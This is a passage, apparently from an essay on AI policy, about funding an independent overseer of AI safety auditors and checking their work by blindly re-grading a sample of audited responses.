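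If a separate body hired 20 experienced evaluators from a field of a few hundred, it would noticeably reduce the number of people doing audits. It would also recruit from the organisations it oversees and lose staff to them, as the accounting board did. It would need funding that neither auditors nor developers can withhold. A compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers provides most of the accounting board's funding, and a similar levy on large AI developers would work if they couldn't vote on its size.

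The overseer could repeat only part of each audit, as in Gujarat, where engineers re-measured a fifth of the readings. Blindly re-grading 80 of the 400 pathogen responses would take one of the overseer's experts about 11 hours. If the auditor had wrongly accepted 26 of the developer's errors, as the deferring grader did in the earlier illustration, the sample would contain about five of them. That is enough to prompt questions, although the overseer's own mistakes would make the comparison less reliable. Re-grading can't reveal a bad rubric, so the overseer would also have to ask who wrote it and whether the auditor had been free to use another.
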